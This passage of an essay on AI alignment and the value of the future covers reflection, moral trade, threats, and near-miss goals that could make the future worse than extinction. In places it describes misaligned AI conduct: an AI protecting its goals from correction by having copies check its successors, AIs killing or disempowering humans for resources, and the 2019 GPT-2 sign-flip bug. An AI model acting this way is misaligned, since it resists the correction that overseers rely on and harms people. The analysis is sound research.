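Philosophers distinguish between wanting the good *de re* and wanting it *de dicto*. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates the difference with Alice, who believes that helping the poor is best. She wants the good *de re* if she wants to help the poor and would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. She wants it *de dicto* if she wants to do whatever is best, and would change what she does if she changed her mind about what that is.

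The fact-counting AI could be of either type. One version wants knowledge worth having and mistakenly thinks that the positions of grains of sand qualify. If it is shown a good argument that they don't, it stops counting them. The other version wants as many known facts as possible. It can follow the same argument, and even agree that people would find its archives worthless, and still have no reason to stop.

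Yudkowsky's point that an AI would see no reason to restore a missing value applies to the second version. The first version's existing goal would give it a reason to change its mind. But the two might give the same answers throughout training, because the difference shows only when the AI meets an argument that its current idea of what is good is wrong.

An AI that learns from human judgements may not come to want the good *de dicto* either. Forethought suspects that most people would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect their views to survive it unchanged, or find their more reflective self alien and unwelcome. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might guess that after a very long period of reflection they would no longer favour their partner over anybody else, and buy the present anyway. Other people accept reflection only within limits, much as politicians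 choose advisers who already share their outlook. An AI with this attitude might question everything except, say, the belief that biological humans matter above all else, and then reason very well about how to serve them at the expense of digital minds.

### Whether reflection leads to the same place

Some disagreements about values are really disagreements about facts. Two people may argue over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A superintelligence should be good at settling such factual disputes, and at spotting errors of reasoning that anyone would admit once shown them. It could also run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

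Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and women's rights. Forethought considers this weak evidence that reflection leads to the truth, because we judge the change by the values it gave us. The change may also have causes that have little to do with reflection. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

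Much moral progress also came about because victims of injustice protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them every day. Strikes wouldn't threaten an AI in permanent control, so humans might also lose this way of correcting it.

People who broadly agree today may disagree after much more reflection. Forethought compares reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. If we model each person as taking one-metre steps in random directions, they are typically about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and 1.4 kilometres apart after a million.

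Now suppose that a landmark attracts both walkers, so that before each random step, each moves 1% of the way to it. They then typically stay about 10 metres apart, however long they walk. After a thousand steps, someone who started a kilometre away will be about as close to the landmark as everybody else. So reflection can correct even a large initial error if something attracts goals as the landmark attracts the walkers, but otherwise it doesn't correct even a small one.

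#### If there are no moral facts

Antirealists have trouble identifying a point that everyone's reflection would converge on. On the simplest version of subjectivism, one future is better than another for you if and only if you now prefer it, and other people's reflection is unlikely to lead them to your present preferences. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what you would prefer after ideal reflection, but must then explain what makes reflection ideal. An objectively correct way of reflecting seems like the kind of thing subjectivists doubt exists. If each person instead reflects in their own preferred way, Forethought sees little reason for them all to reach the same result.

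Carlsmith's two classical utilitarians, who disagreed about the best possible pleasure, would also have to agree on exactly what pleasure is and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. The best experience may be one that nobody has ever had. Forethought says that relying on shared human preferences here is like expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. People who value more than pleasure must also agree on what else matters and how much.

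The method of reflection is just as unspecified, and small differences in method can have large effects. For example, an AI might score moral theories for simplicity and for how well they fit our intuitions, then adopt the theory with the best weighted average. A small change in the weights could lead it to adopt a very different theory.

| Theory | Simplicity | Fit with intuitions | Score if simplicity counts for 35% | Score if simplicity counts for 40% |
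|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only happiness matters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.705 | 0.72 |
| Many things matter | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.70 |

Moving the weight from 35% to 40% changes which outcome wins. Reflection therefore turns a very small difference in method into a much larger difference in outcome, with one AI filling the galaxies with bliss and the other with varied and accomplished lives.

Checking the result of reflection afterwards may not help, because an AI will approve of the reasoning that led to its values, whether it came to care only about bliss or about variety. Even two copies of the same AI might end up with different values if they considered the same arguments in a different order. If a far better-informed version of ourselves recommended a future that we couldn't understand, we would have to decide whether it had learned something or gone wrong. Under antirealism, there may be no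 fact about which had happened, only a choice about how far to defer to it.

Different ways of reflecting could still lead to similar conclusions about what to avoid. Hardly any would lead an AI to favor torturing people or covering the planets in paperclips. Reflection could therefore remove an AI's worst errors even if it never led to one best future.

### Whether the AI would act on the answer

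If moral realism is true, people who reflect on their goals could converge on the facts about value. Forethought thinks convergence is more likely in that case, but far from guaranteed, because the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motive not to do it. If they are right, people who like their present goals have a reason to avoid learning the truth, because it could change what they want. Other philosophers deny this connection, in which case people could learn the truth and still pursue the same goals.

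*Beyond Existential Risk* describes how decision-makers might protect themselves from persuasion, either by irrevocably committing their resources to their present purposes or by arranging never to hear arguments that would change their minds. An AI that used copies of its original self to check its successors for altered goals would be protecting its goals in a similar way. If the original wanted the good *de re*, it would treat every moral discovery its successors made as a fault to repair.

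Much of this case relies on people's self-interest and attachments, which an AI might not share. Developers could try to train an AI to follow moral arguments wherever they lead, which might be easier than changing a dictator. But such an AI would also follow a bad argument to a conclusion that no human could recognize as wrong.

There is an argument that even a weak wish to do good would be enough. Selfish desires tend to be satisfied quickly, while the wish to do good can always use more resources, so a rich enough agent should end up spending nearly everything on doing good. Let x be the number of star systems an AI spends on its private desires and y the number it spends on the good:

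U = 1,000 × ln(x) + 0.001 × y

The AI uses star systems for itself until one more would add only 0.001 to the first term, which happens when x is a million. It gives the rest, almost all of the 10^22 star systems, to the good, even though it cares so little about the good.

The argument fails if the AI has another desire that can never be fully satisfied. For example, if it also wants archives of facts and values them at 0.002 per star system, the archives get everything that would have gone to the good. Forethought suggests that people could have such desires too, like collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to themselves. It also notes that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn. This is modest evidence about what far richer people would do, and even weaker evidence about what an AI would do.

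### What could draw different minds together

Agents who are unsure what is best might come to agree by pooling what they know. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities can't disagree about the chance of something once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. People who start with different probabilities can also converge if the evidence is strong. Suppose one AI gives a moral theory a 60% chance of being true and another gives it 30%. If both then see evidence that is 100 times as likely when the theory is true as when it is false, their estimates rise to 99.3% and 97.7%.

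This works only if something counts as evidence for a moral theory. If nothing does, the estimates stay at 60% and 30%. The reply is therefore much stronger under realism, where an argument or an experience might indicate the truth. It also applies only to agents who want the good *de dicto*. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, their goals may still differ however much information they share.

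People might instead come to want one another's wishes met, in which case little would be lost if their other values stayed different. An AI that wanted people's wishes met would have a reason to give them futures it didn't otherwise value. But it would have to decide whose wishes count, and it could create new people whose wishes were very easy to satisfy. Forethought warns that designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, and an AI that cared only about satisfying wishes would see nothing wrong with this.

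Forethought concludes that shared human preferences are too weak to lead people to the same narrow target, so agreement would have to come from something in the world itself. The arguments for the correct view might be much better than those for any other. Or the value of an experience might be part of how it feels, so that anyone who had the experience would be inclined to believe it good. An AI that wasn't conscious would lack this second kind of evidence.

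Such a pull should affect humans, aliens and AI systems alike. Forethought therefore thinks it more likely that a reasonably large share of all these minds would converge, or hardly any, than that humans would converge with one another and AI systems would not.

How much we lose by putting a nearly-right AI in control instead of humans depends on which minds would converge on the good through reflection. If hardly any would, a human-run future would probably miss the best outcome too, so we may lose little by comparison. If many kinds of mind would, an AI that wants the good *de dicto* could reach the same outcome as humans would have. The loss is greatest if those who look for the good tend to find it, and humans would have looked for it but the AI doesn't.

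### Errors that heal and errors that don't

Mistaken beliefs are the easiest errors to correct. If the fact-counting AI fills planets with archives because it wrongly believes that people enjoy reading them, it can discover its mistake just by watching what people do. Wanting people to enjoy themselves is enough to make it change course, even if it doesn't want the good *de dicto* (that is, whatever the good turns out to be).

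A wrong weight can also be corrected if the AI holds it tentatively and can learn that it is wrong. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that variety matters greatly. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if variety matters greatly as if it doesn't would raise that probability to about 91%. If the probability had started at exactly zero, no evidence could have raised it. So an AI may recover a value that its makers left out, but only if it isn't certain that its list of values is complete.

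Reflection won't fix an AI's indifference to correction, because the AI won't act on its mistakes unless it already cares about being right. A faulty method of reflection may be harder to notice. The AI sincerely looks for its mistakes and corrects many, but it uses the faulty method to decide what counts as a mistake. More time and intelligence may only move its goals further from the right ones.

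Even an error that reflection would later correct can do permanent damage if the AI acts on it first. An AI that converts a tenth of the reachable galaxies into archives before it changes its mind may be unable to recover them. It would usually lose little by thinking first, since it could fit millions of years of simulated thought into a much shorter time, but it would have reason to do so only if it suspected it might be wrong.

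## How much value sharing and bargaining could save

An AI that never suspects it is wrong could still leave part of the future to people with better values. If those people held even a share of the resources, or could bargain for the things that matter most to them, they could save some of the value that would otherwise be lost.

### A fixed share

Suppose an AI with permanent control sets aside 1% of everything within reach for people who hold the true values, and uses the rest for something worthless but harmless. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, those people get 200 million. On a linear view, the future keeps about 1% of the value it could have had. On a bounded view with a low ceiling on what humanity adds, the future keeps nearly all of that value, because a tiny part of the 1% is enough to get close to the ceiling.

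The table compares smaller shares, using the same curve as before, on which a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.8.

| Share set aside | What it contains | Value kept, linear view | Value kept, low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million galaxies | 0.01 | almost 1 |
| One billionth | 20 galaxies | 10^−9 | almost 1 |
| One trillionth | a fiftieth of a galaxy | 10^−12 | almost 1 |
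| One part in 10^22 | one star system | 10^−22 | 0.8 |

These figures assume that people use their share perfectly. If they achieve only a tenth of what is possible with it, a 1% share is worth 0.001 on the linear view. The AI's own share may also have value. If the AI achieves a twentieth of what is possible with its 99%, that share is worth about 0.05, five times as much as a perfectly used 1% share. So on the linear view, a small share for people matters most when the AI's own projects are nearly worthless.

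Giving human interests a small weight in an AI's goal doesn't guarantee them even a small share of resources. Suppose the goal is 1% human good and 99% archives of facts, with each scaled so that using all the resources on it would score 1. If both scores rise in proportion to the resources used, each unit of resources adds 99 times as much to the AI's goal when used for archives, so the archives get everything.

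The result changes if the AI values human good along the curve in the table, which levels off. The first few star systems given to people then add a great deal to the AI's score. It keeps giving them more until another star system would add only as much as an archive, which happens at about 5 billion star systems. Even if the weight on human good were only one trillionth, people would get about 50,000 star systems. They would then have lost almost nothing on a low-ceiling view, but kept only about five parts in 10^18 of the value on a linear view.

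### Moral trade

Two groups with different values can also both get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society where most people would be close to satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, which is plenty by its values, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, so they keep 99.999999995% of the value they could have had.

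If the groups had divided the galaxies by population instead, and the utilitarians were a tenth of the population, they would have kept only 10%. The majority would have gained almost nothing from its extra 18 billion galaxies.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as any trade that is possible only because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice without something in return, but each thinks the deal makes the world better.

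People can trade even when they directly oppose each other. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Because the donations would roughly cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the opposing donation to cancel only half of their own, leaving the equivalent of $500 for their side. So each prefers the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

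Whether a trade is possible depends on what would happen without it, which Ord calls the default. People who trade freely accept only outcomes they prefer to the default. People who already own a few galaxies can exchange them for things they value more, but if an AI controls everything and the default leaves people with nothing, they have nothing to offer. Forethought mostly imagines groups bargaining before they settle space widely, over claims to resources nobody has reached yet. After a lock-in, people would keep what they had secured in earlier bargains only if the AI's goal included honouring those bargains.

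Trust is another obstacle. Ord points out that Victoria has to trust both that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Contracts and inspections can help with the first problem, but they can't show what someone would have done without the deal. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts much more reliable and to find many more trades that benefit both sides. A superintelligence might also predict what each party would otherwise have done, but someone who expected to be rewarded for becoming a vegetarian would have a reason to keep eating meat until the deal was made.

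### Wanting the same matter

The division of the galaxies works because the two groups' views are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can satisfy both almost completely. Groups might want resources in different places, as in that example, or at different times. For instance, people who care most about those alive today might trade distant galaxies to people who don't mind waiting, and ask for little in return.

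Two views can also be compatible because a single use of resources, called a hybrid good, is valuable according to both. Suppose hedonists want bliss and their neighbours want wisdom, and each group controls half of the galaxies. If the hedonists create bliss without wisdom and their neighbours create wisdom without bliss, each group gets half the value it would get from using all the galaxies its own way. If they instead fill all the galaxies with people who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these people 90% as good as its own ideal, each gets 90% of that value.

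Trade does much less for two linear views that want to use the same matter in very different ways. Let h₁ and h₂ be the value of the best hybrid good on each view, as a fraction of the value of that view's favourite use. If each group's favourite use is worthless to the other, a hybrid good can make both better off only if:

h₁ + h₂ > 1

Suppose two groups each control half the galaxies. If each uses its half only for its own goals, each gets 0.5. Filling all the galaxies with a hybrid worth 0.9 on both views would give each group 0.9, but a hybrid worth 0.4 on both would leave them worse off than keeping to themselves. Forethought expects hybrids to be worse for most linear views if the most efficient way to produce value on each is very specific. For example, a machine designed to produce as much bliss per atom as possible probably couldn't use any of its atoms to produce wisdom.

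#### When similar views gain the least

Forethought suggests that people with similar views may gain less from trade than people with different views. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie could probably make a good bargain with Claudia, since they care about different things. She has little to gain from trading with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both their gods.

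A nearly-right AI can be hard to bargain with because it wants the same resources we do. Suppose it wants to fill every galaxy with happy minds of a slightly different design from the right one, which we want. We would both want the same stars at the same time. An AI that cared only about the solar system would have values much further from ours in one sense, but we could give it the solar system and lose almost nothing.

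A strange goal doesn't guarantee a good bargain, though. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible also wants all the matter. The only advantage of a different goal is that the AI might want different resources, or fewer of them.

Whether a compromise design would help depends on how quickly value falls as the design changes. Suppose the right design is at 0 on a line, the AI's favourite is at 1, and each side values a design at distance d from its own favourite at 1 − d². A design halfway between them is worth 0.75 to each side, which is better than the 0.5 each would get by splitting the galaxies. If they value designs at exp(−10d) instead, the halfway design is worth only 0.007 to each. Splitting is then much better, although half the galaxies still go to minds that we consider almost worthless. So bargaining helps if value falls gently around the best design, but small errors lose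 the most value when it falls steeply.

Trade may also add little because splitting the galaxies equally could already capture most of their value. If the AI's minds are 80% as good as ours by our values, an equal split gives us 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 of the value we would get from having all the galaxies, so trade could add at most 0.1.

#### How large a share the right view might have

If the true values are linear and trade can't do much for them, how far they are realized depends mostly on how many resources their holders control. Forethought sees some reason for hope because few people today have values that concern whole galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Everyone else might give up distant galaxies for very little. But wealth and long reflection could lead many more people to want galaxies, some for selfish reasons.

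Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. For example, if one person in 1,000 is an altruist of this kind, altruists would be about one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies. If everyone in that competition had equal resources and all the altruists had the right values, the future would achieve about 1% of the possible value rather than 0.1%, which is still a loss of 99%.

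### Small amounts of kindness

An AI might also leave people something without any bargain, because it cares about them a little. How much it would have to care depends on how much it would lose by sparing them. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI with no concern for us would kill us for our resources, or to stop us from building a rival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that killing humans would gain an AI only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to lose, even a tiny preference for or against human survival could determine whether the AI spares us.

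Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend much more than that on helping aliens or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI's preferences would include nothing similar.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) responds to the argument that an AI would spare us because doing so would take so little of its resources. An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would have to give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that energy to keep Earth sunlit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of a $170 billion fortune, which Arnault doesn't give to everyone who asks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we would be safe just because sparing us would take so little,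 but it doesn't show that an AI would lack the slight concern that Christiano has in mind.

The more important disagreement about the fraction of value kept may be over what a small human future is worth. Soares accepts that people might get a spare asteroid, an alien zoo or even a star, but says this matters little compared with securing the cosmic endowment, meaning all the resources that a civilisation from Earth could reach. He is right on a linear view, where even perfect use of Earth's sunlight would achieve only about five parts in 10^32 of the possible value. On the low-ceiling view, leaving people that sunlight would keep 0.8 of the possible value if Earth alone could support a common-sense utopia. People could therefore agree about what an AI would do with us and still disagree about whether nearly all value had been lost.

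*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says it is fairly likely that people will live very well on a tiny part of the cosmic endowment, with no prospect of ever getting much more. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say that human extinction is overwhelmingly more likely and that most of the exceptions would still be catastrophes.

Some have warned that an AI with some concern for us might still edit humanity to suit itself. Christiano thinks ordinary kindness includes asking those you are trying to help and stopping if they hate the idea. Soares worries that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

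A nearly-right AI would presumably care about people far more than one part in a trillion, so it might well pass Christiano's test. But if it cares only about people who already exist, it can satisfy that concern with a few star systems and use the other 10^22 for something else. If value scales linearly with resources, its kindness would then save almost none of the future's value.

### Threats

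Once several groups have power, they can threaten one another as well as trade. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her, whether he refuses and she carries out the threat, making animals suffer, or he gives in and she spends his resources on things he considers worthless.

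A small number of carried-out threats could destroy most of the value of an otherwise excellent future. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, in the worst possible way, and use the rest perfectly. If bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future is:

0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

But if bad things count 100 times as much:

0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01

Forethought uses these figures to show how much depends on the weight given to bad things. With a weight of 100, the future stops being mostly-great when carried-out threats use about 0.5 per cent of all resources. At the same weight, if groups use their other resources only a tenth as well as they could, spending 0.1 per cent of all resources on carried-out threats makes the future worth less than nothing.

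Bad things might count for more than good things because suffering matters more than happiness, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce. Bounded views can have the same effect if they limit goodness but not badness and sum the two separately.

People with the right values may be at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

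Laws against threats might help, but someone would have to decide what counts as a threat. For example, it isn't a crime for Bob to tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Forethought doubts that groups with very different values would all accept a legal system that reliably stopped harmful threats, or that such a system would be stable.

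It is hard to say how common threats would be. There is little public writing on them, partly because drawing attention to the subject could make them more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats deeply. One advantage of undivided power is that an AI that controlled everything would have nobody left to threaten it.

### What bargaining achieves on different views

Forethought works out whether trade could produce a mostly-great future if at least some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to hold the correct view and act on it. The answer depends on which view is correct and on whether people can prevent threats. The middle column of the table assumes groups spend a small but significant share of resources carrying out threats.

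| Correct view | If some threats are carried out | If nobody carries out harmful threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint summing, bads not weighted heavily | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, joint summing, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling, separate summing | Unlikely, with a value of zero at best | Likely |
| Linear, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views are compatible | Unlikely unless other views are compatible |
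| Linear, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other views are compatible |

The right-hand column's entry for separate summing seems too optimistic. With a low ceiling, one star system's worth of bad things from any source is too much, so a large civilisation would also have to prevent cruelty and neglect almost perfectly.

The results still support some precautions that require fairly little sacrifice. On several views, giving easily satisfied groups a small fraction of the cosmos would get them nearly everything they want. Preventing threats would help on most views, so Forethought thinks it would be worth considerable sacrifice.

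These arguments about agreement and trade also led MacAskill to revise his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value at less than 1% of what was possible. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5% to 10% after looking at the arguments more closely. He and Moorhouse think partial agreement followed by trade is a more realistic route to a mostly-great future than almost everyone coming to share the right values.

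### What could prevent a good bargain

Bargaining can't help the right values if none of the bargainers hold them. Suppose one person in a million has the right values, which today would be about 8,000 people. A randomly chosen ruling group of a million people would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, while a group of 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance. Forethought therefore counts concentrated power as a serious obstacle to a mostly-great future, and a single AI with permanent control is about as concentrated as power can get. Its developers could give it several sets of values, each with its own share of resources, but only before the lock-in.

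A majority could also ban things that matter enormously to a minority. Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit. These drugs are arguably not very harmful to society, and some people value them highly, but most people don't. Similarly, a majority that was happy with just the Milky Way might vote to keep every other galaxy as wilderness, which would benefit the majority very little but deprive the utilitarians of nearly everything.

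Bargaining may also work better early on. People who aren't yet rich may trade their claims to distant galaxies for long, comfortable lives. Once they have those lives, their remaining desires may be linear in resources, and they could want the galaxies for themselves. People also don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, which could make them more willing to agree on a fair procedure now than after they find out.

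### Many agents with the wrong values

The cases so far assume that at least one agent has the right values. Carlsmith finds that many people also feel a future shaped by many powerful agents would be safer than one shaped by a single agent, even if none of those agents shared their values, but he finds this intuition hard to justify. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, we don't gain anything by having others fill parts of it with staples and thumbtacks. The agents might even find it worthwhile to combine their goals and act as a single agent.

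Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example of many agents holding one another back so that none can push its goal to the extremes where slightly different values favor very different outcomes. An agent with rivals has fewer options, but it can still choose the best of them by its own values. He takes more seriously the idea that something good comes from agents having to live alongside one another, as species in an ecosystem do. But nobody has yet explained how that would make the result better by the values of someone with no power.

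The case for having many agents is stronger if some of them might have good enough values. Suppose each of 100 AI systems independently has a 10% chance of having excellent goals and otherwise has worthless ones. If one system controls everything, the expected value is 0.1. If all 100 divide the resources equally and don't fight, the expected value on a linear view is still 0.1, though the outcome varies much less. On a low-ceiling view it rises to almost 1, because there is a 99.997% chance that at least one system has excellent goals, and a hundredth of the cosmos is enough to fulfill them.

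But this depends on the AI systems making different mistakes. If developers train all 100 on similar data by similar methods, the systems may all have the same flaw, and dividing the universe among them would save no more value than giving it to one.

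## When a nearly-right goal gives a future worse than extinction

Dividing the universe among several AI systems limits the damage only if those with bad goals do nothing worse than waste their share. An AI that fills its galaxies with paperclips adds almost nothing to the value of the future, but one that fills them with miserable minds reduces it. An AI is more likely to create minds at all if its goals are close to ours.

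Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, uses "near miss" for an AI whose goals fall just short of the right ones, possibly with disastrous results. People already cause near misses on a small scale. Some Buddhist groups buy birds to set them free, and hunters then catch the freed birds and sell them again, a trade that wouldn't exist if nobody cared about birds.

A goal that has nothing to do with minds doesn't guarantee a value of zero, though. A paperclip maximiser might simulate people in unbearable pain because the results were useful, and nothing in its goal would count against it. An AI with nearly the right goal might at least avoid the worst kinds of torture. It might also misunderstand what makes something conscious, and so create far fewer conscious minds than a well-aligned AI would. Tomasik therefore doesn't think it's obvious that near misses lead to the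 most suffering overall.

### A reversed sign

In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, but an error makes it maximise −V, so it brings about whatever we would consider worst. The more accurate the description, the worse this outcome is, because the AI can identify more precisely what we hate.

Something similar happened to a language model in 2019. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with 774 million parameters to continue texts in ways that people rated highly. The training maximised, roughly:

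r − βD

Here r is the reward model's score, and βD is the penalty for moving away from the original model's natural-sounding language. While Ziegler and colleagues were reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, because the model would also gain by moving away from natural language. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, and the two reversals of that term cancelled out. In effect, the model maximised:

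−r − βD

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when given an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. They suggested that raters should be able to halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

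The damage was trivial, and the engineers could train the model again. But the incident shows that capable engineers can make this kind of mistake. The result was so bad partly because the penalty still worked; a more thoroughly broken model would have been harmless. Tomasik gives a human example from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which did more harm than a meaningless reply would have done.

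Developers could guard against a literal reversal by using error-correcting memory or having independent teams specify the goal. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues for a wider margin of safety, with an AI's design kept far from any design that would lead to something worse than everyone's quick death and a universe of paperclips.

Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal, so that the worst possible event is somebody writing a certain code on a piece of paper. If the goal's sign were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of torment. He rejects this idea because an AI working normally would realise that such an event could happen only because its goal mentions it, and would want to remove the decoy from its successors.

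His preferred solution is for early AI systems to do limited tasks without containing a full description of human values. People labelling examples for such a system could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign would then be much less likely to direct the system towards torment.

This might work for a limited system, but it is hard to apply to an AI that will run the future. Such an AI may have to choose between a painless death and a life of agony, and it can't choose well if its goal treats them as equally bad.

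### Suffering as a side effect

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that powerful agents cause on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of their other goals, and suffering that arises without their intervention. An AI whose goal had its sign reversed would cause suffering on purpose, as would an agent that carried out a threat. An AI with a nearly-right goal seems more likely to cause it as a side effect.

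For instance, suppose people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The creatures it makes could have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind here than if the sign of the AI's goal were reversed, since the AI isn't trying to cause any. But there could be a vast number of these minds.

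Correcting one part of the AI's goal could make this future worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's, persuading the AI to care about cows could make the future 2.8 times as bad.

#### A wrong exchange rate

An AI could also understand both happiness and suffering but be wrong about how much happiness makes up for suffering. Suppose it can build either of two kinds of society. One produces 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering around each star, and the other produces 70 units of happiness and no suffering. If the AI gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness, it values the first society at 80 and the second at 70, so it builds the first everywhere.

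If a unit of suffering is really ten times as important as a unit of happiness, the first society is worth 100 − 200 = −100, and the AI has chosen a future worse than nothing over one worth 70 per star. An AI that weighs two good things wrongly still produces something good, but one that weighs suffering wrongly against happiness can produce a future with negative value.

The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) gives a related warning about an AI whose goal is to maximise happiness. It might accept a great deal of accidental suffering while building its utopia, because it would judge the happiness lost by avoiding that suffering to matter more than the suffering itself.

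#### Workers whose welfare doesn't count

Earlier, we imagined an AI that looked after 100 billion people, with lives worth 1 each, and treated 100 trillion digital workers as tools. The workers' lives were worth 0.05 each, so the future was good but wasteful. If their lives are worth −0.05 instead, the total is:

100 billion − (0.05 × 100 trillion) = −4.9 trillion

The total becomes negative once the average worker's life is worth less than −0.001, even though all the humans could still be delighted.

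We don't know whether digital workers would suffer. Evolution seems to have produced pain because it helps guide behaviour, and something like pain might be useful for training digital minds too. The Foundational Research Institute also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that might suffer without any way to complain. There could also be an enormous number of digital minds. *Digital Minds* describes how fast electronics could let a digital mind fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours, and cites a warning that digital suffering could soon far exceed all other suffering.

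On some views of population ethics, the future could be worse than extinction even if the workers never suffer. Critical-level views count a life as a gain only if its total wellbeing exceeds some positive level. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a future of happy but very short lives could then have negative value. If the critical level is 0.1, a worker who exists for one pleasant afternoon, with a total wellbeing of 0.05, counts as −0.05. The future with mildly happy workers is then also worth about −4.9 trillion.

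#### Lives that go on too long

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post, observes that preventing extinction is a much simpler target than making people flourish. An AI that learned to value human life, but not people's wishes about their own lives, might keep everyone alive whatever their condition. Suppose someone has 100 good years, worth 1 each, and the AI then keeps them alive for 10,000 more, worth −0.02 each. That life is worth 100 − 200 = −100, but an AI that counts years of life would rate it a great success.

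#### Copying our own mistakes

Even an exact copy of present human values might not be good enough. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) warns that an AI could faithfully follow our current values and expand factory farming, spread the suffering of wild animals, or replicate lives with severe, chronic suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes an "animal gap" in AI governance, which usually leaves animals out or treats them as resources. Many people also want wrongdoers to suffer, and an AI could learn that desire from us.

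### How much suffering it takes

Suppose a civilisation uses a share s of its resources for bad things and the rest for good things. If a unit of resources does w times as much harm when used for bad things as it does good when used for good things, the value of the future on a linear view is:

V = (1 − s) − ws

The value is zero when 1 − s = ws, which gives:

s = 1 / (1 + w)

If bad things use a larger share than this, the future is worse than extinction. The table also gives the break-even share for a civilisation that uses the rest of its resources only a tenth as well as it could.

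| Weight on bads (w) | Break-even share, other resources used perfectly | Break-even share, other resources used a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

In draft work that takes account of moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If equal amounts of each take equal resources to produce, an otherwise perfect future could devote between 9% and 20% of its resources to bad things before its value became negative. MacAskill expects humanity, if it survives, to achieve only 5% to 10% of the possible value. If a future used its other resources that poorly, a far smaller share devoted to bad things would make its value negative.

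The weight w applies to resources that cause as much harm as they can. Suffering that is only a side effect would usually be much milder. Let q be how well a civilisation uses its good resources, as a fraction of the best possible use, and let d be how harmful its bad resources are, as a fraction of the worst possible use. The break-even share is then:

s = q / (q + wd)

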